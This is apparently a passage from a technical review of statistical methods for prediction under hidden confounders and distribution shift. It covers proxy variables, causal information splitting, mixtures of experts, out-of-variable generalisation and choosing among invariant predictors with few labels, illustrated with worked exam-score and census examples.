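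Reddy and colleagues tested proxies for a hidden cause U in a synthetic experiment. They generated X as 0.3U plus noise, Y as X − 2U plus noise, and each proxy as 0.1U plus noise. U averaged −2 or 2 in the training environments and 0 or 4 in the test environments. As they increased the number of proxies from 0 to 20, the mean squared error and the estimated change in the outcome relation both fell. Both also fell when they reduced the noise in a single proxy, and when they had 20 hidden causes and added a proxy for each.

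If every noise term has variance 1, and U also has variance 1 within each environment, 20 of these weak proxies reduce the average risk in the two test environments from about 22.4 with no proxies to 11.8. A model that has U itself has an average risk of 1.

The proposition also implies that extra features should differ more between environments among people with the same outcome, but the estimate of this difference stayed at zero throughout the experiment. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the problem. The experiment also kept each proxy's link to U fixed, so it didn't test what happens when that link changes.

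### Proxies that mix stable and unstable information

Some measurements reflect both a cause of the outcome and an effect of it. For example, a parent's opinion of a school may depend on both the teaching and their child's exam result. If parents in a new school react more strongly to results, the part of their opinion that reflects the result becomes misleading. Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues call such a variable an ambiguous proxy in *Causal Information Splitting* and try to keep only the part that reflects the cause.

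The method needs at least one proxy that the analyst trusts, such as the inspectors' rating. The analyst trains two models to predict the rating from the parents' opinion, one on students who passed and one on students who failed. Among students with the same result, differences in opinion that come from reactions to the result are unrelated to the rating, so they don't help predict it. Each model's output therefore keeps mainly the part of the opinion that reflects teaching. At prediction time nobody knows who will pass, so the final model uses both outputs as features, along with the rating.

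The theory assumes that the hidden variables don't directly affect each other, that the proxies don't directly affect each other, and that the ambiguous proxy can be separated into its two parts. Mazaheri and colleagues call separability their strongest assumption. Without it, some unstable information may still reach the predictor.

A test of the method used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The models were trained on data from 2019, before the pandemic, and made predictions for 2021, during it. Education was the trusted feature. The ambiguous features were commuting time, which changed as people worked from home, and enrolment in government health insurance for people with low incomes, which changed because a pandemic rule kept people enrolled.

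| Features | Average accuracy in 2021, nine states |
|---|---|
| Education, commuting time and insurance | 68.8% |
| Education only | 69.2% |
| Education and the filtered features | 69.8% |

The filtered features beat the unfiltered ones in five states and lost in four, including California and New York. The average gain of one point is modest, especially since Mazaheri and colleagues chose this small set of features to make the effect of each one easier to see. Using all three features directly was best for predictions within 2019.

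### Unlabelled data from the new environment

Schools usually know their students' study hours before the exam. If the analyst also has ratings W from the new school and knows their noise variance, they can update the predictor without the new school's scores. After subtracting the noise variance from the variance of W, the analyst can calculate β and γ from the training data as if W were U. In the new school, the covariance of X and W equals the covariance of X and U, so the analyst can use it to calculate the new correlation between X and U.

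With a teacher lottery, the updated predictor is X + 0.61W and its risk is 1.39, compared with 1.50 for the old predictor. At a correlation of −0.6, the updated predictor is 0.7X + 0.5W and its risk is 1.32, compared with 1.68 for the old one. The update removes all the error from lost invariance, leaving only the error from lost information. The update requires the rating to mean the same thing in both schools.

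García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, use unlabelled data without a proxy. Their outcome equation has no intercept, and they assume that the hidden part of the outcome averages zero in every environment. With one feature, the averages satisfy E[Y] = βE[X]. If students average 2 on study hours and 2 on the exam, β must be 1, even though the regression slope is 1.6. Multiplying the difference of 0.6 by the variance of study hours gives the covariance between study hours and the hidden part.

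The method then assumes that this covariance stays the same. In the earlier common-cause case, the variance of X rises from 1 to 4. The analyst can see this change without any scores and lowers the slope to 1 + 0.6/4 = 1.15, which gives a risk of 1.91, compared with 2.72 for the short predictor. The method would fail in the lottery school, where the covariance is zero but the distribution of X is the same as in training, so the slope would stay at 1.6. It would also fail in a school with better teachers on average.

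With several features, the method needs at least as many environments as features, and the environments' average feature values must differ in enough directions. With one feature, the feature's average must not be zero, but it is zero in the standard exam example. García Meixide and Ríos Insua developed a Bayesian version. As the data come closer to violating these conditions, the original version becomes numerically unstable, while the Bayesian version relies more on its prior assumptions. In their simulations, the Bayesian version's prediction intervals contained the true outcome about as often as intended.

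Reddy and colleagues use unlabelled data more simply, by giving the model summaries of each environment's features, such as the mean and quantiles of X. This recovered the correct direction of the relation between X and Y in their linear example. It also helped in nonlinear tests with distant environments, though proxies helped more. The summaries work only if the hidden cause is what makes the features differ between environments. For example, if a campaign increased study hours, the model would wrongly infer that the teaching had changed.

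### Switching between specialised models

Prashant and colleagues train a mixture of experts, with one model for each of a few possible values of the hidden cause. The system combines the models' predictions using weights that depend on the input and adjusts those weights for how common each value is in the new environment.

Here is how the weights change with invented numbers, apart from the pass rates, which come from the earlier logistic example. Half the training students have good teaching. Of these, 80% attend study hall, compared with 20% of those with poor teaching. A student who attends therefore has an 80% chance of having good teaching. Among students who attend, 95% pass with good teaching and 27% with poor teaching, so the combined forecast is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 27%, or about 81%.

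In a new school, 32% of students attend, compared with 50% in training. If p is the share with good teaching, attendance should be 0.2 + 0.6p, so p = 0.2. The chance that a student who attends has good teaching falls to 0.16/0.32 = 50%, and the forecast falls to 61%. The two specialised models stay the same, and only the weights used to combine them change.

Nobody recorded teaching, so the 80% and 20% have to be estimated. Prashant and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the probability of each hidden condition from the features, using a proxy such as a rating of good, fair or poor. They choose the probabilities so that the conditions account for the relation between the features and the proxy. Many sets of probabilities fit equally well, so they add a penalty to select one. The proxy is needed only in training. Several training datasets with different mixtures of the hidden conditions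 can replace it, and only one of them needs labels.

The method requires several assumptions:

- Every hidden condition in the new environment must also occur in the training data. Otherwise there is no specialised model for it.
- Within each condition, the relation between features and outcome must stay the same, and so must the distribution of the features. If the new school had simply made study hall optional, the drop in attendance would reveal nothing about teaching.
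- Given the hidden condition, the proxy must be unrelated to the features. It must also have at least as many values as there are conditions.
- For each condition, some people's features must make it more likely than not. If that probability is η, the error in the inferred probabilities is at most of the order of (1 − η)/(2η − 1), which is 0.125 for η = 0.9 but 2, and so uninformative, for η = 0.6.

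In a synthetic test with three hidden conditions, the most common condition in the new environment made up only 15% of the training data. The method was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for ordinary training and 52.3% for the best alternative. In a version with several training datasets instead of a proxy, it was right 81.1% of the time, and no other method exceeded 49.0%.

Prashant and colleagues also used census data, treating a recorded variable as hidden.

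| Outcome | Hidden variable | Ordinary training | Best of six other methods | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Public health insurance | Age | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | State | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income | State | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Same address a year ago | State | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

The method came first every time, though its lead in the last row is smaller than the variation between runs. Three of the alternatives had the true hidden values during training, so they didn't fail for lack of information. But the tests satisfy the first assumption by design. In the first three tasks, a group that made up 5% of the training data made up 95% of the test data. In the income task, two of the three training sets included people from Puerto Rico, who made up 90% of the test set. A company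 with data only from California couldn't use the method this way. Two of the tasks also used artificial proxies. Reddy and colleagues call for methods that work when the new conditions never occurred in training, and when the hidden cause is continuous.

### When another dataset records the missing cause

A cause missing from one dataset may be present in another. In *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023) give the example of a hospital that records lifestyle, blood tests and disease, and a research laboratory that records blood tests and genes but not disease. They call the laboratory's task of predicting disease "out-of-variable" generalisation, because no dataset contains both genes and disease.

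They prove that requiring the two predictors to agree, on average, about the shared features isn't enough to determine the laboratory's predictor. But the hospital's prediction errors contain more information. In the exam example, suppose that one school has recorded hours and scores, and another has recorded hours and teaching quality. If U is independent of X, the short predictor's error in the first school is γU + ε. Its variance, γ²Var(U) + Var(ε), can't separate teaching from noise. Its third moment, the average of the cubed error, can:

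E[(γU + ε)³] = γ³E[U³] + E[ε³].

If the noise is symmetric, the last term is zero. Suppose a few teachers are exceptionally good, so U is skewed, and the second school's records give E[U³] = 2. If the average cubed error in the first school is also 2, then γ = 1. If it is 0.25, then γ³ = 0.25/2 = 0.125, so γ = 0.5. The second school can then use the full-parent predictor even though it has no scores.

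The errors can also reveal an interaction between X and U. If the equation includes a term κXU, the average cubed error among students with X = x is (γ + κx)³E[U³]. With γ = 1, κ = 0.5 and E[U³] = 2, this average is 2 at x = 0 and 6.75 at x = 1.

Guo and colleagues assume that the causes are independent of each other and that the noise is Gaussian and additive. U must also be skewed, because otherwise both moments are zero, and it must have the same distribution in both places. The estimate can be far off if the causes are dependent. For example, if X = 0.6U + η with symmetric η, and the analyst fits a straight line, the average cubed error is 0.64³ × 2 and the estimate of γ is 0.64 instead of 1. The method is therefore least reliable when the omitted cause is correlated with X, which is also when omitting it does the most harm.

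Guo and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with skewed causes, 10,000 observations and very little noise. When the outcome was linear in its causes, the method's mean squared error was 0.32, compared with 0.31 for a model trained on complete data and 0.45 for one that set the missing cause to its average. With squared terms, which the theory doesn't cover, the errors were 0.71, 0.57 and 1.50 respectively. The method also beat models trained on fewer than about 100 labelled examples from the new environment. Guo and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

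### A few labelled examples from the new environment

A school that has some exam results can use them to choose among predictors trained elsewhere. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies how many results this takes in linear regression. (Kostin and Yang also worked on the earlier study of shifts in unfamiliar directions.) The analyst uses partial knowledge of the causes to list feature sets that might be invariant, fits a predictor to the training data for each set, and uses the labelled examples, here the exam results, to help choose among them.

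The number of examples needed to pick the best candidate depends on the margin, the difference in risk between that candidate and the others. In the lottery school, the candidates 1.6X and X have risks of 2.36 and 2.00, so the margin is 0.36. With a sample of about 65 students, the candidate with the lower error is the better one 95% of the time. If the school's correlation is 0.2, the margin is 0.12 and the analyst needs about 540 students for the same accuracy.

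Combining candidates can give a lower risk than picking one. At a correlation of 0.3, both candidates have a risk of 2.00, but their average, 1.3X, has a risk of 1.91. Kostin and colleagues build their procedure on methods that combine candidates. With n labelled examples, it needs a margin of the order of log(number of candidates)/n, while ordinary cross-validation may need one of the order of 1/√n. With two candidates and 100 students, these are about 0.007 and 0.1, ignoring constants. They also prove that no method can reliably match the better candidate when the margin is much smaller than their procedure requires, even with unlimited training data.

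Causal knowledge is most useful when the new environment is very different, because larger shifts generally produce larger margins. It also helps more when there are many features. Fitting a new model with 100 features to 200 students adds error of the order of 100/200 = 0.5 times the noise variance, whereas choosing between two existing models adds error of the order of 0.003. These gains require plenty of training data and a new environment whose features don't differ too much from those in training.

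They also require a good candidate, and there may not be one if a cause is missing. In a school with a correlation of −0.6, the candidates 1.6X and X have risks of 3.08 and 2.00, while the best slope, 0.4, has a risk of 1.64. With one feature, fitting a new slope to only 20 students gives an expected risk of about 1.73, so a model trained only on the new data is better here than either candidate. When the margins are large enough, the procedure of Kostin and colleagues does no worse than such a model.
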